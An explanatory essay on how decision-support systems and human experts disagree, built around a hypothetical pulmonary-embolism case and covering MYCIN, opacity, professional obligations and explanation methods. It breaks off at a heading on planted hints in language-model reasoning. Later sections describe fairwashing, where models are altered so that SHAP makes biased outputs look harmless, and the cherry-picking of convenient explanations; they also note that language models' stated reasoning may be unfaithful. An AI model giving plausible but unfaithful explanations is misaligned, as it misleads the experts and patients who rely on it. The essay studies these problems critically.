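# Explanation and disagreement between intelligent systems and human experts: ethical, legal and societal responsibilities

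## The systems, the experts and the obligations between them

Intelligent systems are computer programs for tasks that normally take human judgment, such as diagnosing an illness or assessing a loan. Many now advise trained professionals, including doctors, nurses, judges and mathematicians. When the advice contradicts a professional's own view, the professional has to decide what to do and answer for the result. Research on explanation and disagreement between intelligent systems and human experts concerns what the expert can fairly expect in such cases, and from whom. It draws on computer science, philosophy and law. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and some of it may not apply in courts or banks.

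In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe a hypothetical case that they drafted with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A CT scan shows a subsegmental pulmonary embolism, a small clot in one of the outermost branches of the lung arteries.

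The hospital uses a system, PE-TER, to recommend treatments for such clots. Its options are close monitoring without drugs, a full dose of anticoagulants (drugs that stop clots from growing), a short course of anticoagulants with a lower risk of bleeding, and thrombolytic drugs, which doctors keep for exceptional cases. PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, and the hospital has used it in routine care for more than five years. In this case, PE-TER recommends the full dose, while Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without drugs. Pozzi and colleagues later add that the patient seems stable and worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. PE-TER may work mainly from the scan, perhaps with the patient's record, while Dr Parker can see and talk to the patient.

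Both choices are defensible. R V, Machur and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots*, found no randomised trial data to guide the decision. Among low-risk patients on anticoagulants, roughly 0.8% have another clot within 90 days, and in some series up to about 5% of people on these drugs have a major bleed. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many untreated patients would have another clot, so it is hard to weigh that risk against the risk of bleeding. In practice, most patients get the drugs, but *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism* accepts structured monitoring as an alternative for selected low-risk patients who have a high risk of bleeding and no clot in the large veins of the leg. The case description doesn't mention the leg veins, so readers cannot tell from it who is right. Pozzi and colleagues use the case to test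 rival rules about who should defer to whom.

"Disagreement" here means only that a system's output differs from the expert's judgment or preferred course of action. Pozzi and colleagues use the word this way and add that disagreement in this sense does not make the system an agent.

### Types of system, and why some are opaque

PE-TER is a decision-support system, which is software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Molina (2026) grades systems on five levels by how much they leave to their users in *What Is an Intelligent System?* At the first level, a system only supplies information. At the second, where PE-TER belongs, it recommends an action and the user carries it out. Systems at the third level act after the user confirms each action, those at the fourth act under supervision, and those at the fifth act alone. Molina argues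 that systems which only recommend need to justify their recommendations, because the human manager has to take responsibility for the decision.

The explanations a system can give depend on its design. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infectious diseases, contained about 500 rules that its builders wrote by hand with medical experts. Each rule linked findings to a possible organism and carried a number between −1 and +1 for the strength of the link. The program worked backwards from a possible conclusion, searching for rules that would support it and prompting the physician for the facts those rules required. It could therefore list the rules behind any diagnosis. If PE-TER worked like this, Dr Parker could check whether it had used any rule about earlier bleeding.

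Such a list can record every step without giving a doctor a reason they can weigh. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, recall that the traces from expert systems of this period were often hard even for developers to interpret. They were largely unintelligible to the systems' users, because experts in the field did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own.

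Developers of a trained classifier give a neural network thousands of examples with the right answers attached, such as scans marked positive or negative, instead of writing rules about the subject. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit those answers. For a new patient, the network outputs a label, usually with a score. Any explanation generally has to come from a separate method applied afterwards, and is called post-hoc. Molina illustrates the options with a refused loan. One method would list how much debt and income each contributed to the refusal. Another would give a counterfactual, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with debt at 35% instead of 65%. For a scan, the explanation is usually a heat map of the regions that most influenced the output. A heat map from PE-TER would presumably highlight the clot, which would not help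 Dr Parker much, since she agrees that the clot is there and is worried about the bleeding.

A language model, a network that developers train on large amounts of text, can produce the recommendation and explain it in ordinary prose. Dr Parker could ask why it had not recommended the short course and get a paragraph in reply. Of the three types, this comes closest to a conversation with a colleague. But the model is again a network of numerical weights, and Molina warns against taking its written reasoning as an accurate description of how it produced the answer.

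People call a trained model opaque because access to all of its parts does not show why it gave a particular output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes this opacity from corporate or state secrecy and from the reader's lack of technical training. A hospital could address secrecy through its contract with the supplier and lack of training through staff courses, but neither would remove the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that generative systems are "grown more than they are built", and writes that when such a system summarises a document, its makers do not know precisely why it chooses some words over others.

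Researchers disagree about how opaque neural networks are. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports on tiny networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A substantial effort to understand one with 432 parameters failed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more hopeful, with the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The two views may be more compatible than they seem, because Hilton wants a full account of how a network does its task, and researchers can know what most neurons respond to without having such an account.

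Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, has moved away from the goal of fully understanding them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey gives present-day safety work as a main reason. He also reports that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful as a check. One alternative is to translate a model's internal state directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's internal numbers in words and a second to rebuild the numbers from that description. The descriptions became more informative during training, although they were not explicitly rewarded for faithfulness.

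All of this is laboratory work, and it would not be available to Dr Parker during a shift. Her position may even get worse as systems improve. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more types of evidence PE-TER can process, the harder it becomes for her to tell which factors influenced its output. People can still learn a good deal about an opaque system. A developer can measure how often it errs and on which patients, and can share those results without understanding how it works internally.

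### Obligations and who bears them

An ethical obligation rests on moral reasons and holds even where no rule requires it. If PE-TER does not use what patients say about their fears, its developer ought to tell clinicians, because they may otherwise give its recommendations too much weight.

Legal obligations are enforceable and come from statutes, contracts and courts. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

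Societal obligations concern effects that show up only across many decisions. R V and colleagues warn that software which detects more tiny clots, without getting better at identifying the ones that matter, could worsen overdiagnosis. Even if every reading were correct and no patient had a complaint, more people would take anticoagulants for clots that would never have harmed them, and some would bleed as a result. Whoever puts such software into hundreds of hospitals owes the public some check on this.

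The same requirement can be ethical in one place and legal in another. The American Medical Association recommends that, with few exceptions, a human who can override the system take part in medical decisions. This is professional guidance for a doctor in Ohio, while a doctor in Lyon has a similar requirement in statute. In practice, the difference affects who can complain and what happens to a hospital that ignores the requirement.

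Several parties bear these obligations, and each controls something that the others do not:

- The developer chooses the training data and what appears on the screen. Molina notes that checking an explanation against the system's actual workings takes the developer's knowledge of the internals, so the duty not to supply misleading explanations falls mostly here.
- The employer (a hospital, a bank, a court service) buys the system, sets how much time an expert has for each case, and decides whether an override counts against anyone. In the financial organisations that Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, internal risk and legal teams had to review every model in use.
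- The professional body sets the standard of competent use. Preece and colleagues observe that the main computing societies also ask their own members to attend to ethical, legal and societal issues, so there are professional duties on the engineers' side as well.
- The regulator can demand evidence about a system and penalise those who fail to provide it.

A developer may meet its obligations by clearly stating PE-TER's limits, while a hospital fails to meet its own by leaving its doctors no time to read the statement. Dr Parker also has obligations, above all to be able to give the patient reasons for her decisions.

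PE-TER is not on the list, because nobody can hold it to account or make it pay damages. Saying that a system "respects" an obligation is shorthand for saying that the people who bear the obligation have designed and set up the system to meet it, and have evidence that it will continue to do so. Molina describes how developers build permanent goals and social norms into autonomous systems, so that a self-driving car, for example, does not follow a passenger's request to ignore traffic law. If PE-TER's developer has a duty to warn doctors about patients who are unlike those in the training data, PE-TER respects that duty when it shows the warning for those patients and not for others. A trained model has no explicit rule for an inspector to look up, as a rule-based system would, and the developer's good intentions prove little, so the evidence has to come from tests on many cases, including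 difficult ones.

### The expert's claims and the patient's

In earlier work, Preece and colleagues distinguished the person who uses a system's output to make a decision from the person whom the decision affects. Dr Parker makes a decision that affects the patient, as a judge does for a defendant and a loan officer for an applicant. The decision-maker and the affected person tend to want different things from the same system. According to *GFGE* (2026), a paper on methods of explanation, a domain expert may ask whether a prediction agrees with knowledge of the field, while an affected person may ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it.

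An expert's entitlements follow from her responsibilities. A hospital that holds Dr Parker answerable for a decision must give her what she needs to make it well: what evidence the system had, how reliable the system is for patients like this one, and real freedom to depart from its output. Whether or not a system is used, patients are entitled to care that serves their interests, to the facts about their own condition and to reasons from someone who can defend them. A defendant is also entitled to contest the evidence. European data protection law gives information rights over automated decisions to the people those decisions are about, not to the professionals who use the system.

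The two sets of claims mostly support each other, since Dr Parker cannot tell the patient what she does not know herself, but they can also conflict. Suppose she chooses monitoring over the drugs the system recommended. The hospital owes her room to use her own judgment, and she would have little if every recommendation she rejected counted against her. Pozzi and colleagues argue that when doctor and system agree about the scan but differ about the treatment, the doctor then has a duty to tell the patient about the embolism. A patient who hears about the clot may well want to know that a validated system recommended drugs for it. If Dr Parker mentions this, the patient may lose confidence in a sound decision, and the conversation will be evidence that she had a warning if things go badly. If she doesn't mention it, she protects her discretion, but the patient agrees to monitoring without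 knowing something that many people would want to know.

The patient's claim looks stronger here. Dr Parker would have to discuss anticoagulants as an option even if PE-TER did not exist, so disclosure adds only the source of one recommendation. Dr Parker's own claim is mainly against the hospital, which can meet it by not treating a reasoned override as misconduct. Some conflict remains, because the hospital cannot promise her how a court would view the override.

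Other patients may also have a claim to privacy. Preece and colleagues note that subject-matter experts favour explanations by example, and Dr Parker might like to see the past patients who most resemble this one. Bhatt and colleagues report that outsiders may be able to reconstruct training data from some explanations. One hospital's records will not contain many close matches for a 75-year-old with kidney disease, an old bleed and a tiny clot, so the patients shown may be easier to identify.

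Research on explanation has given experts less attention than one might expect. MYCIN is a partial exception, since its user was a physician. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) recount in *Explainable AI* that the European idea of a right to an explanation helped prompt the later wave of work on neural networks, and that the needs of end-users drove much of it. Preece and colleagues add that developers, theorists and ethicists, rather than users, wrote most of the literature. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) criticizes researchers for often developing explanations from their own point of view instead of their audience's. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) found that most technical work still assumed a generic user.

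Practice seems to have followed a similar pattern. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that machine learning engineers were the most common audience for explanations, with domain experts second. They list eight deployments, of which five served engineers, including the only one in healthcare. The other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. The sample is small, and the proportions may well have changed in the seven or more years since the interviews.

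They also found that organisations generally took the domain expert's judgment as the standard for a good explanation, and many tried to minimise the gap between the two. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, but it would serve Dr Parker poorly. She needs to know why the recommendation departs from her judgment, and an explanation that engineers had adjusted to match her intuitions would hide the reason.

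## What an explanation has to give an expert

The people who built the first medical advice programs wanted explanations mainly so that doctors could find the program's mistakes. Gorry, who worked on a program for acute kidney failure at M.I.T., wrote in 1973 that experts could use and improve such a program only if it gave its reasons in terms a physician understood. The experts could then correct a faulty step. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the developers of MYCIN, describes his essay as a great influence on them.

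### MYCIN's "why" and "how" commands

MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing the rule in English would give doctors a partial justification for the program's questions, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, added a second command, HOW, and made the program record its goals and the rules it had tried for each.

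Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a sample consultation with MYCIN about bacteria in a patient's blood. The program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions, about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, already hold. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up one goal and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism.

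HOW works in the other direction, from an established fact to its grounds. MYCIN displays another rule as the grounds for the organism's use of oxygen, and for the stain it shows that the doctor supplied the answer at question 11. A doctor who had mistyped that answer could find the mistake this way.

The limits of these commands became clear when Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program didn't record the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, perhaps for a child with a life-threatening infection that no other drug will treat. MYCIN also tried rules in the order its builders had entered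 them, and that was often the only reason it asked one question before another.

Clancey noticed something similar in people. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not.

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked 146 physicians what a computer consultant should be able to do. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. The physicians rated fifteen possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions came first, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and becoming the standard for acceptable practice came last, at −0.80.

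Teach and Shortliffe's survey is good evidence that the doctors who responded wanted explanations, but it could not show whether explanations would improve their decisions. The answers also don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that physicians would reject dogmatic advice even from a system with impressive accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe asked about perfection, and a doctor may think it unreasonable to demand a system that never errs while still preferring an accurate system without explanations to a worse one with them. More than half of the respondents had also signed up for a course taught by researchers who developed such systems.

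### Four accounts of one recommendation

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output. A justification gives reasons for thinking the output is correct, whether or not those reasons produced it. MYCIN could explain its advice against tetracycline by citing its tetracycline rule, but it could not justify that advice.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses Swartout's older definition of a justification, which is that it shows a system's actions are reasonable by the principles of the field. In medicine, this means connecting a recommendation to what doctors know about causes and how to treat patients. According to London, either the system or the expert who relies on it can make this connection.

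People also use "explanation" loosely for transparency (access to a system's parts) and for evidence of reliability (a record of how often the system's outputs are right and in which cases). The table applies all four ideas to PE-TER's recommendation of a full dose of anticoagulants for Dr Parker's patient. The wording and figures are invented.

| Type of account | Possible wording | What it leaves open |
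| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | The clot's position and the fast heartbeat raised the score for the full dose most. Kidney disease lowered it slightly. | Whether these are good grounds for treatment |
| Justification | Anticoagulants reduce the risk of another clot. For a patient with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, this benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding. | Whether anything like this produced the recommendation |
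| Transparency | The network's weights, the training code and a description of the training records are available to download. | Almost everything a doctor on a shift would want to know |
| Evidence of reliability | Specialists agreed with PE-TER in 88 of 100 past cases of small clots, and in 11 of the 18 where the patient had bled before. | Whether this patient is one of the exceptions |

Most technical methods of explanation supply only the first of these accounts. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) call the results of these methods descriptive. A method may show that a model gave a feature a large weight, but the model did so because the feature helped it produce accurate results in training. Anyone who wants to know why the feature *should* count has to ask the people who chose the data and trained the model.

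Preece and colleagues suggest combining several explanations in layers. Their example is a wildlife monitoring system that labels a photograph "gorilla". The bottom layer is a heat map, the middle layer names the gorilla features in the highlighted parts, and the top layer has test examples in which the system does not mistake humans for gorillas. They call the middle layer justification, which seems fair for a label, since having a gorilla's features is a good reason to call something a gorilla. A treatment is harder to justify this way, because a list of features can't show that a drug is the right choice without a judgement about how much risk of bleeding is acceptable to prevent a clot.

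### What Dr Parker has to do with the advice

Dr Parker has to check the recommendation against evidence that PE-TER may have lacked. She knows that the patient has bled before, seems stable and is afraid of anticoagulants. Before she can use these facts, she has to know which of them PE-TER already had. If it had the history of bleeding and still recommended the full dose, she may think that it gave the bleeding too little weight, but she would count the bleeding twice if she treated it as new evidence against the recommendation. If PE-TER did not have the history, she is right to treat it as new. A list of inputs would show her which facts it had. She could also run the case again with the bleeding removed from the record to see how much difference it made, and she does not need to understand the network to do either.

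Dr Parker also has to give the patient reasons. The patient wants to know whether the drugs are worth the risk for someone with their history, and a list of weighted factors does not answer that. If Dr Parker chooses monitoring, she can justify it from her own medical knowledge alone. It is harder if she defers to PE-TER only because it usually does well, since she can then tell the patient about its record but little else. Some patients would accept that, but the developers of MYCIN thought that doctors needed more, because a physician who is morally and legally responsible for acting on advice has to understand why it is appropriate.

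Finally, she has to notice when a patient is outside the range of cases PE-TER handles well. An explanation of one output doesn't help much with this, because the software would produce a heat map even for a patient unlike anyone in its training data, and the map might look ordinary. She needs to know how many similar patients the developer tested PE-TER on and how often it was wrong about them. An automatic warning would be even better, because she has so little time.

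In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) holds that users care about why a particular output is correct, and that general facts about a model matter more to people choosing between models. That looks wrong here, because Dr Parker needs the general facts to decide how seriously to take a particular output.

On the whole, these requirements are easier to meet than a demand to show how the system works internally, because a developer could supply the inputs, reruns and test results even for an opaque system. The remaining difficulty is deciding what to tell the patient when Dr Parker defers.

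### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some philosophers would not let her defer at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An expert who acts on a system's advice is morally responsible for the decision.
2. To decide responsibly, the expert must be able to give suitable reasons for the decision.
3. If the decision follows the system's advice, those reasons must include the grounds on which the system produced it.
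4. With an opaque system, the expert cannot know those grounds.
5. Therefore, an expert cannot responsibly follow the advice of an opaque system.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of moral duty. Drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they argue that a duty binds two people only if each could take the other's place and would accept the same claim. A loan applicant who demands fair treatment from a bank employee must grant that the employee could demand it too if their roles were reversed. Both must also be able to share reasons. An AI system cannot change places with an applicant, so the duty stays with the employee. An employee who endorses an opaque recommendation has no reason to share except that the system produced it, and so acts as the system's instrument. For Brand and Nannini, explanations have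 moral value because they let the employee examine the grounds for a prediction and adopt or reject them.

London argues against the idea that responsible medicine depends on reasons of this kind. *“Just” accuracy?* quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, although nobody can explain why it works. London thinks empirically confirmed accuracy matters most. Clancey's physicians, who followed rules they could not justify, fit his description well.

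Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Signs of reliability include systematic testing and a history of successful use. If they are right, the reasons for a decision don't have to include the system's own grounds, because its record is also a reason. They also expect little from adding a simpler model that people can read. As *Transparent AI* (2021), a commentary on their paper, puts it, such additions cannot fully overcome the opacity of the original.

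Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability is enough to determine what a doctor should do. A doctor may be justified in believing an output and still have to work out whether acting on it would be good for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling, but see the difference between justified belief and justified action as one reason to remain afraid.

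Mishra goes further in defence of opaque systems, arguing in his Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, that doctors can rely on them, share decisions with patients and remain accountable without explanations. He adds that insisting on models simple enough to read may mean accepting less accurate ones, although researchers dispute this.

The comparison with lithium holds only in part. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows she is prescribing it because trials have tested it on people with her patient's diagnosis. Dr Parker may not know which facts about her patient led to PE-TER's recommendation, or whether the system's overall record applies to people with kidney disease and an old bleed. Test results for that group would make the two cases much more alike.

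Defenders of opaque systems also point out that doctors' judgment is opaque, since people often make up reasons after the fact. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts this but notes that patients can question a human decision-maker about the parts of a decision that matter to them. This reply is weaker when the system is a language model, because it can answer such questions too, though its answers may not accurately describe how it works.

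Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that even reliable black boxes make care less effective and less respectful when doctors cannot explain decisions to their patients. He would allow such systems only for patients in desperate circumstances, or where the doctor can confirm the output independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. This seems too strict, because a patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate advice and feel respected by a doctor who is honest about where it came from.

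Chan's worry matters more when people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Accuracy alone doesn't answer the complaint of a patient who loses a place in intensive care to someone else. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* examines disputes over whether further treatment is worthwhile. Lack of transparency is already a major cause of these disputes, so opaque systems may suit them poorly, although greater accuracy might compensate for the opacity.

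Robbins distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently from those they cannot, which helps to show how far the argument from reliability extends. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy shows whether it was right. Nobody can verify that a job candidate was the best one, because even if the person does well, someone else might have done better. Whether the scan shows a clot can be checked, as with the mole, but whether a full dose is the best treatment is closer to the hiring case. If the patient takes the drugs and has no second clot, nobody will know whether monitoring would have worked as well. A claim that PE-TER performs as well as clinicians therefore has to rest on agreement with specialists or on results across many patients, and there are no randomised trials to show which treatment those specialists should have preferred.

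So the premise that an expert must know the system's own grounds is too strong. A radiologist can responsibly rely on an opaque clot detector that has tested well on patients like hers. Brand and Nannini's charge does not apply to her, since she has examined a reason for relying on the detector and would stop if the results were bad. Dr Parker has less reason to rely on PE-TER, because its record is weaker evidence about the treatment and the choice depends partly on what the patient values.

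A different objection is that explanations would not help even if experts were entitled to them. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, argue that post-hoc explanations can mislead doctors into thinking that they understand a system. These explanations typically come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs, and they may not match how the first one works. Robbins compares the doctor to someone who has to judge a translation from German without knowing any German. He grants that explanations can suggest hypotheses to researchers, such as an unexpected sign of skin cancer, because these can be tested separately. But he denies that explanations have any ethical value. If it matters which considerations decide a dismissal or a treatment, people should evaluate those considerations themselves, and adding a second opaque process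 to the first gives them no way to do so.

This is a strong objection to heat maps and lists of weighted factors, but a weaker one to rerunning the system. When Dr Parker removes the bleeding from the record and the recommendation stays the same, she has observed the system itself and doesn't have to trust a translation. She learns only about the effect of that change for that patient, but this may be what she needed to know.

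### How explanations can shift blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations can shift responsibility away from developers. People blame one another partly for acting on bad reasons. A system that displays reasons may seem to act on them, and so attract blame that belongs to its developers. Explanations can also make the person affected by a decision seem to have had control over it. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with less debt, the refusal may look like their own fault, even if they had no realistic way to reduce the debt. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could exploit both effects.

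Their evidence for the first effect is indirect. In the experiments they cite, people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but people blame such systems whether or not the systems explain their decisions. The claim that explanations add to the blame is a prediction.

Lima and colleagues are mainly concerned with the people whom decisions affect, but an expert may be in a worse position. If Dr Parker follows PE-TER and the patient bleeds, the hospital can point out that she had the heat map in front of her. The heat map would then count as evidence that she had checked the recommendation, even though she could not have used it to do so.

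McDermid and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: tracing explanations back to human decisions made during development. Developers have to choose, for example, how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. If PE-TER's developer had tuned it to favour treatment over the risk of a second clot, a sentence on the screen disclosing this would give Dr Parker useful information and show who had made the choice. Lima and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer much of this information. They want binding regulation and models that people can understand directly.

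### How legal experts judged sample explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations to specialists in European data protection law. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of around half an hour each. In the scenario, a bank's automated system refuses a customer credit if it predicts a high risk. The researchers trained a real model on German credit data, and its predictions were right about 81% of the time. The experts acted as the bank's in-house legal consultant and judged explanations meant for an ordinary customer.

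Every participant saw a chart of how much each factor mattered across all of the model's decisions. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal, which the researchers picked at random:

- a chart of how much each fact about the customer had raised or lowered the score (a method called SHAP)
- a table of similar customers whom the system would have accepted (DiCE)
- a pair of if-then rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result (LORE).

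Each participant judged the same types of explanation twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classified as high-risk and once for a customer it had misclassified.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The overall chart did worst. One participant suspected it was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of credit. Opinions of the if-then rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the rest. A small majority thought the table of similar customers would help someone contest a refusal, but the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. They generally preferred explanations of the individual case, and many wanted plain text alongside or instead of the charts.

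The experts' judgments of the explanations were much the same whether the refusal was correct or mistaken. The researchers asked them whether the explanations were adequate and did not ask them to find errors, so this result does not show that the explanations would have failed to expose the mistake.

The sample is too small for the percentages to mean much, and State and colleagues don't claim their findings generalize. Doctors may also react differently to explanations written for doctors. Still, the participants specialized in this area of law, and several struggled with material intended for bank customers.

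In two of the interviews, the experts argued strongly that an account of how the system reached its decision should come with a justification. One remarked that most of the explanations lacked the kind of argument a person would want to make. A customer who contests a refusal wants to argue that the bank was wrong to count something against them, but a chart showing how heavily it counted gives them only a starting point.

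## Whether the reasons a system states are its real reasons

The legal experts in State and colleagues' study could judge whether an explanation was clear and whether a customer could use it, but not whether it was true of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what determined the output, while plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. A developer can make explanations more plausible by asking doctors what they like to read, but has to test the system to find out whether the explanations are faithful.

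Suppose one hospital in PE-TER's training data treated nearly every small clot, and the network learned to recommend the full dose for scans from that hospital's make of scanner. An explanation that cited the scanner would be faithful, but Dr Parker would find it absurd and rightly discount the recommendation. If the explanation cited the chest pain and fast heartbeat instead, it would seem sensible to her and give her no reason to discount the recommendation.

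A plausible but unfaithful explanation can leave her worse off than no explanation. Without one, she knows she has only a recommendation and a track record, and she weighs the old bleed herself. Suppose instead the screen shows that PE-TER took the bleed into account, but the network never received the record of it. She would reasonably conclude that the recommendation already accounted for her main objection, and she might drop it. She may also repeat the false reason to the patient and write it in the notes, where the next doctor will rely on it.

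Faithfulness matters less when an expert can check the stated reasons completely. A mathematician with a valid proof doesn't need to know how the system found it. The reasons given for a treatment rarely settle whether it is right, so Dr Parker has to trust the system for whatever the explanation leaves out.

### How heat maps, Shapley values and counterfactuals work

A heat map shows how much each part of a scan affects the network's score for one label, such as "clot". One common method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels by the size of the effect. Another covers one patch of the scan at a time, reruns the network and records how far the score falls. Neither method shows which feature of a patch or pixel's surroundings affected the score. If the map is brightest over the clot, the network may have responded to the clot's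 size, its edges or a mark that a radiologist left beside it.

Heat maps can also be fragile. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) cites experiments in which Dombrowski and colleagues changed images almost imperceptibly. The network's output stayed the same, but the heat map could change drastically.

For facts in a patient's record, many developers use Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. The SHAP charts that the legal experts saw are estimates of these values. For a factor *i* among *n* factors, the value is

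$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all the factors, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the system's score when it has only the factors in *S*. The term in square brackets is how much the score changes when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average contribution of *i* over every order in which the factors could be added.

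Suppose PE-TER used only two facts, with these invented scores:

| Facts about the patient | Score for the full dose |
| --- | --- |
| Neither chest pain nor a fast heartbeat | 30 |
| Chest pain only | 50 |
| Fast heartbeat only | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

Chest pain adds 20 points if it comes first (50 − 30) and 50 if it comes after the heartbeat (90 − 40), so its value is the average, 35. The heartbeat adds 10 points or 40, so its value is 25. Together they account for the whole rise from 30 to 90. But half of that rise appears only when the patient has both symptoms, and the formula divides this half equally between them. Equal division is a reasonable convention for sharing winnings, but nothing in the network need correspond to it.

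With 20 facts there are more than a million groups of facts, so the software usually works from a sample. It also needs a way to represent a missing fact, because the network needs a value in every field. It usually fills the gap with values from a reference group of other patients. The example used patients with neither symptom. If the reference group were emergency patients who all had a fast heartbeat but no chest pain, the starting score would be 40, the heartbeat's value would be 0 and chest pain's value would be 50. Both calculations are correct for the same network and patient.

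A counterfactual method searches for a small change to the inputs that would change the output. Suppose PE-TER recommends the full dose at a score of 60 or more. The score falls to 40 without the chest pain and to 50 with a normal heartbeat, so either change would reverse the recommendation. The screen could truthfully display "PE-TER would not have recommended the full dose if the heartbeat had been normal" without mentioning the chest pain, even though the chest pain had the larger Shapley value.

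### How a deployer could choose the convenient explanation

Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Goethals and colleagues illustrate it with an applicant from an Australian credit dataset whom a model had refused credit. One counterfactual program proposed changing only whether the applicant had a bank account, another only the amount of other investments, and a third all fourteen recorded facts, including the applicant's sex. A bank could get any of these facts into the explanation by switching between programs.

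A provider who wants a particular explanation can change the explanation method or its settings. Some methods use random samples and give different results each time, so the provider can also rerun them until they produce an explanation it likes. Goethals and colleagues point out that the chosen explanation would still be technically correct, which would make the choice hard to detect. A provider who controls the model can also alter the model itself. Goethals and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who altered biased models so that SHAP and a similar method made them look harmless.

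The best-studied motive is fairwashing, giving the false impression that a model is fair, and another is avoiding blame. Goethals and colleagues describe what providers could do and have an incentive to do, but not how often they do it. But selection doesn't require bad intent. In research cited by Goethals and colleagues, most developers chose between conflicting explanations by personal preference or some other arbitrary rule.

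Several explanations can be useful when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers look for bugs in their own model. Dr Parker and PE-TER's developer have much the same goal until a patient is harmed. After that, the developer would rather produce a chart showing that the heart rate Dr Parker typed in was decisive than one showing that the network ignored the bleeding. A hospital could prevent the developer from picking the more favourable chart by having it commit to a method, settings and reference group in advance, and by saving what appeared on the doctor's screen.

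Goethals and colleagues also hold that a model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide up the importance of its inputs. The question of how much of the score was due to the heartbeat therefore has several defensible answers. An explanation can still be checked for faithfulness on other questions, such as what the score would have been with a normal heartbeat. The only correct answer to that is 50, so an explanation that gives another number is wrong. Developers would do better to show doctors this second kind of result.

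### Planted hints and the reasoning of language models

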